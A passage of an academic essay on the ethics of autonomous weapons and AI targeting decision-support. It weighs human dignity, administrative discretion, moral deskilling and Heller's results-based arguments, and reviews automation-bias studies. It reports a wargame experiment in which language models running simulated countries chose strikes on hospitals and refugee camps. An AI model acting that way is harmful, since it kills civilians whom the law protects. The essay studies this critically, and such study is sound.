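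A drone could do the same job by finding the driver, sending his picture to an operator and firing after thirty seconds unless she presses a button. This is still an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, but the operator has a formal choice about every attack. If a formal choice is enough to exempt the targeting software from the argument, it also exempts the drone, even if the operator never presses the button.

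So on the first view, the argument applies only to force that nobody can call off. This excludes some weapons as well as decision-support AI, because a person can still stop a supervised drone, just as they can reject a recommendation on a screen.

Shany and Shereshevsky could accept this, since they already count a person on the loop as meaningful human control. Their position would be consistent, but an army could then satisfy the dignity argument just by adding an abort button. Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), reject most of what the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller says in defence of autonomous weapons, but they credit him with reminding readers that humans on the loop are no panacea. Wood and Rebera list several reasons such a person may be unable to intervene. She may not understand the system or be able to follow every step. Events may move too fast for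 her, as they do for anyone supervising high-frequency trading, or automation bias may stop her from acting.

A more demanding reply would use a distinction from criminal law. Courts generally don't blame people for what they could not physically prevent or did not know about, but they do blame people who gave in to ordinary pressure. By that standard, an operator has no choice if the veto lasts half a second, or if they supervise fifty drones and never see the driver's picture. A tired operator who sees the picture, has time to act and trusts the machine anyway does have a choice. This seems the best answer available to Shany and Shereshevsky, because it rules out sham vetoes without requiring anyone to be free of influence. But it leaves open how much time is enough. Half a second is too short and half an hour is plenty, but fifteen seconds is harder to judge. Formal choice then depends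 partly on time and information, as critics of the first view have said all along.

They might instead distinguish approving an attack from failing to stop one. If the person responsible is distracted, the driver lives with decision support but dies with the veto drone, possibly without anyone having decided anything about him. Many people would find that difference important, but Shany and Shereshevsky wrote that what matters is "the mere ability to choose", which the drone's operator has. To prefer approval over a veto, they would have to value making a choice as well as being able to make one. They would then have to account for the officer who approves every recommendation without reading it.

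None of these replies covers the permission argument. Shany and Shereshevsky say their distinction between weapons and decision support holds "at least from a human dignity perspective". In a footnote, they acknowledge that target-identification software can multiply the number of targets, with a real danger of escalation if nothing stops armies from attacking all the lawful ones. An operator who let the thirty seconds pass every time without refusing would satisfy the dignity argument, but her drone would kill as many drivers as one with no operator.

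## Second view: the argument reaches decision support

On the first view, it is enough that the officer reviewing the lorry driver has a button marked "reject". Critics of decision support reply that a power to refuse means little if the person who holds it can't use it. Some share Shany and Shereshevsky's concern with choice but set a higher standard for what counts as a choice. Others argue from the duties of officials or from what organised killing does to the people who carry it out. Critics condemn different things depending on which of these arguments they make.

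### A choice the officer can use

Suppose the officer's queue contains forty drivers, and the aircraft that would attack them has fuel for another half hour. Her screen shows each driver's position, a score of about 95 per cent and the word "recommended". Her commander has just praised the previous shift for clearing its queue. She has a formal choice about every driver because she can reject any entry, but she lacks the time, information and freedom she would need for an effective choice.

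The case for effective choice keeps the first steps of the dignity argument and changes what follows:

1. The choice to refrain matters because it gives attackers some authorship of what they do and gives targets some hope.
2. An attacker who knows almost nothing about the target, and has no time to think about him, has no authorship worth the name.
3. Some decision-support systems put their users in that position.
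4. Those systems therefore wrong attacker and target much as an autonomous weapon does, even though a person approves each strike.

Premise 2 gets some support from Raz, the philosopher from whom Shany and Shereshevsky take the idea of authorship. In the book they quote, Raz says that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence from other people's control. He imagines a woman alone on an island with a wild animal that never stops hunting her. She makes decisions all day, but only about staying alive, and Raz doesn't count her as autonomous. So on Raz's account, which is the source of the dignity argument, autonomy requires more than the ability to choose. The support is limited, though, because Raz was describing whole lives, and an officer can be part author of her life despite a very bad half-hour at work.

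Villar's main complaint in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* is that operators lack information. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to allow its language models in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. Villar thinks that drawing the line there suggests human approval is the central safeguard, and she doubts that approval achieves much. She distinguishes control, which includes being able to step in in time, from judgement, which means working out from the circumstances whether an attack is lawful. Targeting software selects the features it treats as relevant, matches people against them and presents the operator with a finished profile. In Villar's view, an operator who sees only the profile can't recover the circumstances behind it, so the operator's approval becomes a "nominal input".

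Villar gives the example of a civilian who joins in the fighting. He loses his legal protection only while he is taking part, so somebody has to look at what he is doing. Villar does not object to software that only displays what the sensors have gathered, because its users can still work out for themselves who is a lawful target. She also does not want to ban military AI, whereas the campaign group Article 36, in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, wants armies to stop using AI to generate targets.

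These are mistakes about the law, which the human-judgement argument assumes the software does not make. But the same gap in information matters at least as much to an officer who might spare a lawful target. Software could classify people perfectly without reporting the trousers that helped to make Orwell hold his fire. Better accuracy would not fill this gap, because the details that move people to mercy are often legally irrelevant. Newer software can search for context, as Davidovic describes, but it searches for context relevant to the commander's question.

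Information is also of little use without time to check it. Walker-Munro (2023), in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, says that military personnel must be able to take reasonable steps to validate a system's output before anyone issues an order. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, fears that the speed of fast software will become the normal pace of staff work, and that people who slow down to check a result could then face peer pressure or even bullying. He presents this as a risk and cites no study of a real headquarters. Still, an officer needs enough standing to say no without having to defend herself to everyone in the room, and a button on a screen can't give her that.

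A defender of formal choice can answer that soldiers have always had to decide quickly and with little information. A soldier who meets an enemy at a street corner has half a second to decide and knows nothing about the man in front of him. If that soldier has enough agency, so does the officer with half an hour for forty drivers. If he doesn't, the argument implies that most of the fighting in any war is wrong, which hardly anybody accepts.

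The critic's best reply is that the army creates the conditions the officer works under, whereas no one arranged the meeting at the corner. The army chooses how many names go into the queue, what the screen shows and whether her commander rewards speed. It is responsible for those choices even if similar pressures can also arise by chance. This seems right, but it places the wrong with the people who designed her job rather than in the officer's state of mind. It also doesn't cover cases where the army didn't create the time pressure, as when the lorry will reach a crowded town in two minutes.

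This part of the second view does extend the original argument. Both are about preserving a person's power not to use lawful force, and they differ only on what a person needs to have that power. The extension therefore doesn't cover every use of decision-support software. An officer with an hour, the full video and a sympathetic commander has an effective choice even if the software proposed the target. She could accept every recommendation and still have that choice, so a low refusal rate does not by itself prove that nobody could refuse. How far people defer to such software is an experimental question.

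### Officials who must decide

Another argument against autonomous weapons comes from administrative law, which governs how public officials use their powers. *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by the international lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014), proposed viewing modern warfare as a form of administrative action. Lieblich (2016) presented the reasoning to a meeting of experts at the UN talks in Geneva, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

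A statute often says that an official "may" do something, such as grant a licence or demolish an unsafe building. Courts treat this as a choice the official must make case by case. She may adopt a general policy, but she may not bind herself to follow it regardless of the facts, which lawyers call fettering her discretion.

Lieblich cites an English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, about government grants for industrial equipment. Officials had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25, and British Oxygen had bought a huge number of gas cylinders at about £20 each. The company lost. The judges allowed such a policy as long as officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

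Lieblich concedes that lawyers traditionally considered justice and due process foreign to war, because they saw it as a struggle between whole peoples in which enemy citizens could expect to suffer. He thinks this no longer describes most wars. An advanced army now typically fights an armed group, often in a place where no accountable government protects the inhabitants. The attacking state holds power over those people's lives, so he thinks it owes them some of what any government owes to people under its power. He also finds a basis for this in the laws of war. Additional Protocol I requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which he reads as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing.

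Lieblich justifies the duty in two ways. Considering a person's own case shows respect for that person as an individual. It also leads to better decisions in the long run, because no one can foresee every situation when writing a rule. He argues that an autonomous weapon defeats both purposes, since its program determines in advance how it will treat people whom nobody has yet considered. Like Shany and Shereshevsky, he thinks the programmers' discretion doesn't count because they exercised it too early.

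### Sixty taxi drivers

Suppose a city council may revoke the licence of any taxi driver with three proven complaints in a year. Software searches the records for drivers who meet this condition and recommends revocation. It sends sixty names to the official in charge, who approves them all without opening a file.

The software has made no mistakes. Every driver had three proven complaints, so the council had the power to revoke every licence. But one man's complaints all date from the fortnight when his wife was dying, after twenty years of driving without any. The official could have let him keep his licence, but she didn't know there was a decision to make.

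Suppose instead that the council had programmed the computer to send out the revocation letters itself. That would be a plain case of fettered discretion, because the council would have committed itself to revoking every licence it could. The only difference on Monday was that a person clicked sixty times. She had a formal choice each time, so somebody who cares only about formal choice has no complaint. Somebody who thinks that officials must consider each case has the same complaint about both arrangements. (The unread approvals may even be harder to challenge, because the file contains a signature.)

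The official would have done her duty if she had read the files and then revoked all sixty licences. The duty concerns how she decides, so she can meet it however many licences she revokes. Likewise, an officer could consider forty drivers properly and order forty lawful strikes. The argument therefore doesn't help someone who worries that armies use too much of the force the law permits.

In one respect the officer's duty is more demanding than the official's. The taxi driver can write to the council and explain about his wife, and *British Oxygen* requires officials to listen to people who have something new to say. The man in the lorry can't write to anybody, so the officer has to look for any reason to spare him, and she won't find one if she approves the attack without reading what she is approving.

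### What the duty covers in war

Lieblich, writing about weapons, concludes that human beings should make the final targeting decisions. An officer who clicks "approve" has literally made one, but Lieblich's reasons apply more broadly than his conclusion. He doubts that the discretion of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is enough, partly because people rely heavily on computers when they have them.

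He makes a related point about landmines, which also kill long after anyone has thought about the victim. A reasonable commander knows that a mine is stupid, so she is likely to restrict its use. With a sophisticated weapon, she is tempted to rely on its apparent discretion instead of her own. Recommendation software creates the same temptation, and probably a stronger one, because its purpose is to help her decide.

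Lieblich also asks whether states could use such systems where their own citizens were at risk. He points to a 1995 European data-protection directive that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". If Europeans would not accept such decisions for themselves, he finds it questionable to impose them on others. The word "solely" brings back the problem of the sixty clicks, because it isn't clear that approving a decision without reading it makes the decision any less automated.

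The argument is weakest for enemy soldiers, whom the human-judgement argument is mainly about. Lieblich derives the duty from what a state owes to civilians. He tries to extend it to combatants by arguing that the moral case for killing them rests partly on the threat they pose, so an attacker should remain able to notice when a particular soldier poses none. But he says only that the duty "might apply" to them, and he accepts that the proposals he draws on for a duty to capture, including the ICRC's unsuccessful one, may not yet be law. If the traditional reading is right and a soldier's status alone makes him a target, the officer has no legal duty to consider the lorry driver as an individual.

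Even where the duty to exercise discretion applies, it replaces the original argument. Both start from the word "may" in the law, but Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom to hold back for any reason, including a whim. In administrative law, a whim is not a proper reason for a decision. If the official had let one taxi driver off because she liked his surname, she would have misused her power too, and the other fifty-nine could fairly object. An officer who spared one in ten drivers at random would have exercised the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect, but failed in the duty that Lieblich describes.

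### Killing as a system

*Crimes of Dispassion*, by the political theorists Renic and Schwarz, focuses on what happens to people who make such decisions every day, more than on any single decision. Renic and Schwarz point out that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. They are responding to supporters of autonomous weapons, who often say that machines don't rape, panic or take revenge. They accept that soldiers do these things, but they also worry about "intensified systematization", in which an organisation builds killing around classification and calculation.

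To explain how such systems weaken restraint, they borrow three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. Authorization means somebody in authority has approved the violence, so those who carry it out stop feeling responsible. In routinization, the organisation divides the work into small repeated tasks, which leaves fewer chances for moral questions to come up. Dehumanization deprives the victims of their standing as people, and Kelman thought it could also make the perpetrators less than independent agents.

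All three could happen to the officer with the queue. The software's reputation for accuracy gives its recommendations an authority she feels unqualified to challenge. Her task is to clear entries, so she concentrates on clearing them properly. She sees the drivers as scores and positions, and may never feel that she has been told to kill anybody.

People made the decisions in the historical cases that Renic and Schwarz use. In Vietnam, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara tried to manage the war by statistics, and the emphasis on counting enemy dead encouraged soldiers to treat almost anyone as an enemy. In the American drone programme, people approved the strikes and fired the missiles, but Renic and Schwarz report that standards still slipped as the killing became routine. An intelligence source said that people stopped calling a hunted man by his name and that he was "just a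 'selector' to an analyst", meaning a piece of data to follow.

This argument applies to decision support with very little adjustment, because people were in the loop in both cases. Renic and Schwarz say the loss of agency is "not limited to the violent end of the kill chain". *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023), an essay about AI targeting and the erosion of moral restraint, discusses reports of Israeli targeting software.

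The evidence is harder to assess than the argument. Renic and Schwarz chose episodes that had gone badly, so their cases don't show how often systematic methods of war go badly. McNamara's staff rewarded high body counts, and that incentive might have done the damage even without an elaborate system. Some evidence from the drone programme also counts against the argument. Renic and Schwarz say in a note that the dehumanization occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of drone use stress its intimacy and psychological strain. Barack Obama told an interviewer that the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had imposed reforms to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice". If so, someone inside the system could still recognise the problem and act to restrain it.

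Renic and Schwarz also give a reason to treat decision support more leniently than autonomous weapons. They want the people who use force to understand what they are doing, to recognise when to relent and to be able to act on that impulse. They accept that human organisations constantly fall short of this standard, but object that autonomous weapons lack the capacity to meet it. An officer using decision support still has that capacity, though the fear is that years of routine will wear it away.

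### Restraint as something people practise

Scholars call that fear moral deskilling. Harry Braverman introduced the idea of deskilling in 1974 to describe how factory owners used machines and close management to strip workers of their craft knowledge. The philosopher Shannon Vallor later applied it to military ethics. Like Aristotle, she thinks people acquire virtues through practice, much as they learn an instrument. On this view, if machines take over the hard decisions, soldiers will stop practising them and new recruits may never learn how to make them.

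Klaus applies this directly to decision support. He expects staff who no longer plan operations or assess reports themselves to get worse at doing so, and he warns that military virtues such as courage and mercy also require constant practice. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, combines Vallor's account with Kelman's. He argues that a run of successful operations makes soldiers trust the machine, and they come to regard moral scrutiny of its solutions as redundant.

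Güneysu also reports objections from Biggar, who expects soldiers who work with AI to become "differently skilled" rather than less skilled, and from Guha and Galliott, who regard Vallor's prediction for armed forces as speculative. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, and that armies are unlikely to be an exception. This is reasonable, but losing a technical skill to a machine doesn't make a nurse less compassionate, so the argument needs evidence about something closer to compassion.

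His evidence from war is an inference from reports that Israeli soldiers in Gaza ridiculed the dead, in a war in which the army used AI to generate targets. He sees early signs of moral deskilling in this behavior. But he says further research must establish how much of the dehumanization comes from AI, and he mentions other possible causes, including the great inequality between the two sides and the army's rules of engagement. The soldiers who ridiculed the dead may not have worked with the targeting software, and the reports don't isolate its effect from other causes.

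Another doubt is whether sparing an enemy is a skill. Orwell had no training in it and, as he told the story, simply didn't feel like shooting. But he noticed the man's trousers and saw them as a reason not to shoot, and practice might well affect that kind of noticing. An officer who has reviewed twenty thousand entries may no longer wonder what is behind them.

Like the duty to exercise discretion, the worry about systematic killing and deskilling replaces the original argument. Shany and Shereshevsky's dignity argument values the ability to refrain from killing, so it would hold even for soldiers who had never shown mercy. Renic, Schwarz and Vallor care about whether people remain disposed to refrain. Evidence could refute their claim in a way that it couldn't refute the dignity argument. If officers who had used these systems for ten years refused strikes as readily as newcomers given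 the same cases, the claim would be hard to sustain. If they refused much less readily, the result would support the claim and also strengthen the permission argument, since an army whose officers have lost the habit of refusing spares fewer lawful targets.

### Intelligence officers, staffs and orders

The first view's comparison with human advisers is a problem for these critics too. A commander's staff narrows the options before he sees them, and an intelligence officer decides which reports deserve the commander's attention. If a computer-generated list leaves the commander without an effective choice, the material his intelligence staff selects may do the same.

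Orders are an even more awkward case. On Raz's account of authority, an order gives a soldier a reason to stop weighing the merits for himself. The law partly accepts this, because obedience can sometimes excuse a soldier who carries out an unlawful order if the order was not manifestly unlawful. A gunner who fires at coordinates on command hasn't considered anybody's case. Armies have never wanted him to, yet few people think every artillery battery violates human dignity.

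The most promising answer is to look at the whole chain of people instead of one link. The gunner relies on the commander, who relies on the intelligence officer, and she has ordinarily looked at the driver of the lorry. She could have left him off the list because he seemed harmless, or because she was sick of the war. Shany and Shereshevsky place the choice to refrain with the soldier "and others in the chain of command". If software replaces the intelligence officer and the commander trusts its list as he trusted hers, he and the gunner behave as they did before, but nobody has considered the driver.

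This answer explains why the same amount of trust can be harmless in one case and troubling in the other, and it doesn't require human analysts to be wiser or kinder than software. But an analyst whose job is to find targets may never have left a lawful one off the list. And on the formal standard, the commander's power to refuse is enough, whoever or whatever drew up the list. The answer will convince only people who already think that an approval given without reading is worth very little.

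Human advisers can also answer questions, and they sometimes volunteer information nobody asked for. An intelligence officer might mention that the driver keeps stopping to let children cross the road. Language models can answer questions too, so this difference may shrink, but it still matters for a system that shows only a score and a label.

Critics who give this answer must apply it to people as well. An army could set its human analysts a nightly quota of names and allow the commander thirty seconds for each one. He would have as little effective choice as the officer with forty drivers, so anyone who objects to her queue must also object to his. By the same reasoning, these critics should not object on this ground to software that gives a well-rested officer three names, all the video and the rest of the evening to think about them.

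## Third view: the argument already fails against weapons

Shany and Shereshevsky disagree with their critics about decision support, but both sides accept that something is wrong with a weapon nobody can call off. Heller, also a lawyer, disputes even that. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear and anger. Real soldiers are biased, tired and frightened, and Heller expects machines eventually to obey the laws of war better than they do. If he is right, the human-judgement argument gives no reason to object to the drone, so there is no objection to extend to the software that found the lorry driver.

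Heller wrote before *Programmed to Obey* appeared and was answering earlier critics such as Heyns and Leveringhaus. In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* ran two critical responses to his article, and Heller replied to both in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He calls his position consequentialist, meaning he judges a weapon by its effects. In his view, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if it would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and the state has to show that it would. He thinks autonomous weapons could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city.

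### The cost of letting people choose

Leaving the decision to soldiers lets them shoot prisoners as well as spare enemies. Heller says that anyone who counts the lives saved by compassion must also count the civilians whom soldiers kill on purpose, and he thinks these killings almost certainly far outnumber the lives saved. He cites the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 conflict areas where attackers were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. This doesn't tell us how many deaths weapons designed to follow the law would prevent, because an army that intends to massacre civilians is unlikely to buy them.

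Compassion also does nothing to prevent mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes one he made in 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos still wants a person to make the lethal decision in ground combat, with AI to combine the sensor feeds and flag contradictions. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, so he and Heller differ less than their papers' titles suggest.

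Shany and Shereshevsky can answer the point about cruelty because they defend only a soldier's freedom to do less than the law permits, not to do more. If a weapon fired only at lawful targets, and only when a person agreed, a cruel operator could not use it to murder anyone, but a merciful one could still hold back. Decision-support software would come close to this if it proposed only lawful targets and the officer couldn't add her own. Human cruelty is therefore a much stronger reason to limit whom soldiers can attack than to take away their veto.

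A veto can still do harm, since an officer might spare the drivers who remind her of her brother and approve attacks on the rest. Heller quotes the lawyer Jens David Ohlin, who thinks an autonomous weapon would at least not discriminate by race, religion or nationality. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, by contrast, protects a bigoted refusal as much as a kind one. But machines have biases too. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, one of the two responses, notes that people build their own assumptions into training data and labels, and that facial recognition works better on men and on people with lighter skin.

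It is harder for Shany and Shereshevsky to explain why a choice with no good effects should outweigh lives. Suppose soldiers would kill forty civilians in taking a town and autonomous weapons would kill thirty. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough saving of lives would justify the weapons, so they might agree with Heller in this case. But if they say that saving ten lives is not enough, they accept ten more civilian deaths to preserve a power that may not have saved anyone.

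Heller thinks people who would accept this can't be rebutted because they start from different premises, but that conclusion is too quick. Most people would condemn torturing a prisoner even if it saved ten lives, so it isn't absurd to hold that some moral limits should be kept even when more people die as a result. But the prisoner has an overwhelming complaint about what his captors want to do to him, while the enemy soldier in the town may lawfully be killed whichever force attacks. The soldier's complaint is that he has lost the chance that his killer might relent, and it is hard to see how that could outweigh the deaths of ten bystanders. The dignity argument looks much stronger where the weapons would save nobody.

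A target may not even want the chance of pity that an autonomous weapon takes away. Heller, borrowing from the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, argues that a man facing a human killer may suffer the extra anguish of knowing that the killer could take pity on him and won't.

Sparing someone can also lead to deaths later. In another of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War saw a German wandering about in the spring sunshine and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, since he would now tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant because the German might have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. Heller adds that if enough soldiers refused to kill, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it was fighting off an aggressor.

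Nobody knows what the German did next, and he might just as well have deserted. In his reply to critics, Heller says that declining to kill lawfully is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it, but he gives no figures for this, although he describes his argument as empirical. He also cites a statistic that 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy in combat, to show that mercy is too rare to matter. But if mercy is that rare, it is also unlikely to cause either side to lose a war.

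### People whom no gunner sees

Heller's other main objection is that arguments from human judgement would also rule out weapons and tactics that militaries have used for decades. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet sees none of the people below. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range once a helicopter has released it. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine sat in deep water, listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at any that came close enough. Infantry sometimes shoot at a place where the enemy might be hiding to see whether anyone shoots back, a tactic soldiers call reconnaissance by fire. Nobody in these cases considers the particular person who dies. Heller says these practices have drawn no serious ethical objection, and that critics therefore can't single out autonomous weapons for the same feature.

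He aimed this argument at the ICRC, which had worried that the user of an autonomous weapon does not apply intent to each specific attack. The argument needs some adjustment to apply to Shany and Shereshevsky, who ask only that a person be able to intervene. When a commander chooses to shell a hill, the gun crew can refuse until the moment they fire. A commander who launches a loitering drone has also made a choice, but Shany and Shereshevsky say it came too early to count. The adjusted argument is that if an earlier choice is good enough for the shell, it should be good enough for the drone.

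The most plausible answer is that more can change while the drone is in the air. A shell lands within a minute or so, so the commander who orders it is deciding about the hill as it is now. A drone may search for hours, and a mine can wait for months. In that time a unit may start to retreat or a ceasefire may be close, and whoever sent the weapon decided before this happened. On this account, the commander's earlier choice answers the objection for artillery, but answers it less well the longer a weapon operates alone.

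With this answer, Shany and Shereshevsky would have to replace their line between weapons that a person can stop and weapons that nobody can stop with a sliding scale. A drone that searched for one minute and then crashed would be hardly worse than a shell, so they would have to tolerate both or object to both. They would also have to object to the CAPTOR mine, but it seems they could accept that. Few people have ever thought about deep-water mines, so the lack of protest about them is weak evidence that they are acceptable.

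Anyone who demands an effective choice has more trouble with these cases. The gunner can refuse to fire, but he will never see anything about his target that might lead him to refuse. With ordinary artillery, somebody further back may have looked at the target, but in reconnaissance by fire nobody has, because the soldiers shoot to find out whether anybody is there. Someone who thinks an officer must know about the lorry driver before she can freely decide to kill him has to explain why infantry may shoot at a hedge without knowing whether anyone is behind it.

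Schwarz and Renic answer Heller's examples in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the other 2025 response. They say the Mark 46 and the CAPTOR are not comparable to the weapons that worry critics, which will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and act with far more autonomy. They argue that a soldier conducting reconnaissance by fire, even if he doesn't know whom he is shooting at, still understands what it means to kill somebody, which a machine never does. They doubt that programming a weapon whose specific actions nobody can foresee is "really the same" as deciding to kill in the moment.

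The cases do differ in autonomy, but again only in degree. Understanding separates them less cleanly than Schwarz and Renic suggest, because the commander who launches a drone also knows what killing is. He knows nothing about the encounter, but the infantryman shooting at the hedge knows little more. Heller replies that Schwarz and Renic never explain why decisions made in the moment would make war less violent. They could answer that a moral difference need not affect the number of casualties, and this is probably the real disagreement between the two sides.

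Heller would prefer the human decision to come early. He endorses what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful target and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission before anyone launches it. They do this away from the noise and fear that distort judgement in battle, and they don't have to keep up with a faster machine. This is a good argument about accuracy, but an officer who decides before the launch can't respond to a man holding up his trousers on a battlefield that she will see only afterwards, if at all.

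None of this affects the permission argument. An army with a thousand guns can still choose not to shell half its lawful targets, no matter how far away they are or who can't see them.

### Restraint as a programming problem

Perhaps programmers could make machines refuse orders, which would answer the objection that machines can't. Heller discusses this possibility for unlawful orders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed storing the laws of war in a robot's permanent memory, so that changing the stored rules would require permission from two key-holders. A robot built this way would not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, even if its commander ordered it to. Soldiers can also disobey a criminal order, but Heller thinks they are far more likely than such a robot to carry it out.

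Shany and Shereshevsky already grant their opponents that a weapon could be programmed to act lawfully. Restraint goes further, because it means sparing lawful targets, and they concede that programming it would weaken the permission argument. A lottery would test the dignity argument too. Suppose programmers gave a drone a random number generator and told it to spare one lawful target in ten. The outcome would be open until the last second, and the targeted man would have a real chance of being spared. If Shany and Shereshevsky still objected, it could only be because no person had decided to spare him.

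Experiments can test whether the available software shows restraint, or even acts lawfully. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three language models. In each simulation, six copies of the same model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. A copy could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing. Five of the actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

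| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | about one in six | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |
| GPT-4o | about one in three | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two in three | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |

The intervals are wide, and the difference in the average number of strikes was statistically significant only between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Six copies could take at most 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 may have picked a civilian target only once or twice in a hundred actions. But nobody would excuse a general for bombing hospitals just because it happened that rarely. The models also became more destructive as the fighting went on. Drinkall used three real attacks to estimate a death toll for each civilian target and each "dual-use" target, such as a bridge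 or a power station. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These figures are evidence against assuming that a capable model will respect the law without further work. They are less relevant to Heller's claim, which concerns weapons that pass a test these models would fail. The models were general-purpose products running whole countries, and their developers have since replaced them. A programmer could also have eliminated the violations by deleting five items from the menu. But in a real war nobody labels the hospital in advance, and recognising it is the difficult part.

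The experiment also didn't measure restraint in Shany and Shereshevsky's sense. Drinkall left strikes on purely military targets out of the analysis, so the results don't show how often a model had a lawful target available and did not strike it. He mentions another 2025 test, by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders to see whether they would refuse. That test measures lawfulness too. An experimenter looking for anything like Orwell's restraint would have to give a model a lawful order and see whether it ever declined, though an army would probably consider a model that did so defective.

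### Judging decision support by results

Bo mainly objects that pitting humans against machines is artificial, since armies mostly plan to combine the two. When a combined system kills the wrong person, it may be impossible to say whose error it was. She mentions software that treats frequent changes of phone number as one sign that a man is a fighter. A person made that assumption, a machine applied it to thousands of people, and another person approved the result. Bo thinks the useful question is how control is divided within such a system, and with what consequences.

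Heller accepts that this needs study and applies the same test as before. Bo had repeated a warning that decision support can "hamper" its users' autonomy by shaping their choices. Heller says "enable" would be the better word if the software helps soldiers identify targets more accurately and fewer civilians die. He agrees that automation bias is powerful, but says it does damage only when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, the danger is "undertrust", in which people reject good advice for no good reason. He concludes that people should be in the loop only when we can't trust the machine.

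On this view, the officer's power to reject the lorry driver as a target is valuable only as a safeguard, and an army should keep it only while it prevents more harm than it causes. Having a person approve each strike doesn't in itself make decision support better than an autonomous weapon, and decision support could even be worse. Bo thinks the targeting systems that Israel has reportedly used have more potential for error than autonomous weapons, because of their speed and scale and the general climate of risk around them. Shany and Shereshevsky would still prefer the system with a person in it, while Heller would want to see the casualty figures before choosing.

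Those figures barely exist. Bo points out that without a benchmark for people, nobody can say whether machines make fewer targeting errors. Heller answers that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. But the misidentification estimates he cites don't provide that benchmark. One is that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another is that it caused 50 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Both are shares of the harm done, whereas a comparison with machines requires knowing how often soldiers misidentify a target when they attack.

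The evidence on machines is no better. Schwarz and Renic traced two of the accuracy rates that Heller quotes. One, 94.78 per cent, came from a company's own material about software that sorts photographs of consumer goods. The other, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for hidden weapons in places like shopping malls. Even a genuine accuracy rate of 95 per cent could mislead when few of the people examined are fighters. Suppose software examines 1,000 men, ten of whom are fighters, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag nine or ten fighters and about fifty civilians as targets, so more than four out of five of its recommendations will be wrong.

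A fair trial would give the same past cases to officers working alone, to the software alone and to officers using the software, and compare their mistakes. It might show that officers catch most of those fifty civilians, or that they approve them as targets. If the software did best alone, Heller's principle would favour removing the officer. He argues that the duty of "constant care" for civilians would oblige a state to use an autonomous weapon that spared more of them, and the same reasoning would cover targeting software. Lieblich uses the same duty to argue for keeping people involved.

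Someone who judges by results must also decide which results to count. A trial of this kind would measure legal mistakes, so it would not count an officer's decision to let a lawful target go. Heller acknowledges that he assumes compliance with the law is the best way to reduce civilian deaths and unnecessary suffering, and he grants that the law authorises as much violence as it restrains. The permission argument is an objection to that assumption. Software that killed fewer bystanders in each strike could still kill more of them in a year if it led the army to strike much more often, even if every strike were lawful. The permission argument is about how many people die, so Heller can't set it aside as he can the dignity argument, whose premises he doesn't share.

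## Do people still choose when a machine recommends?

An officer with forty lorry drivers in her queue can trust the software too much or too little. Critics of decision support mostly fear too much trust, known as automation bias, but she may also trust the software less than equally good advice from a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Several research teams have measured how people respond to such advice, and some of them tested soldiers or trainee officers.

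### Following a machine that is wrong

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested 236 West Point cadets. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to check the opinion against a guide.

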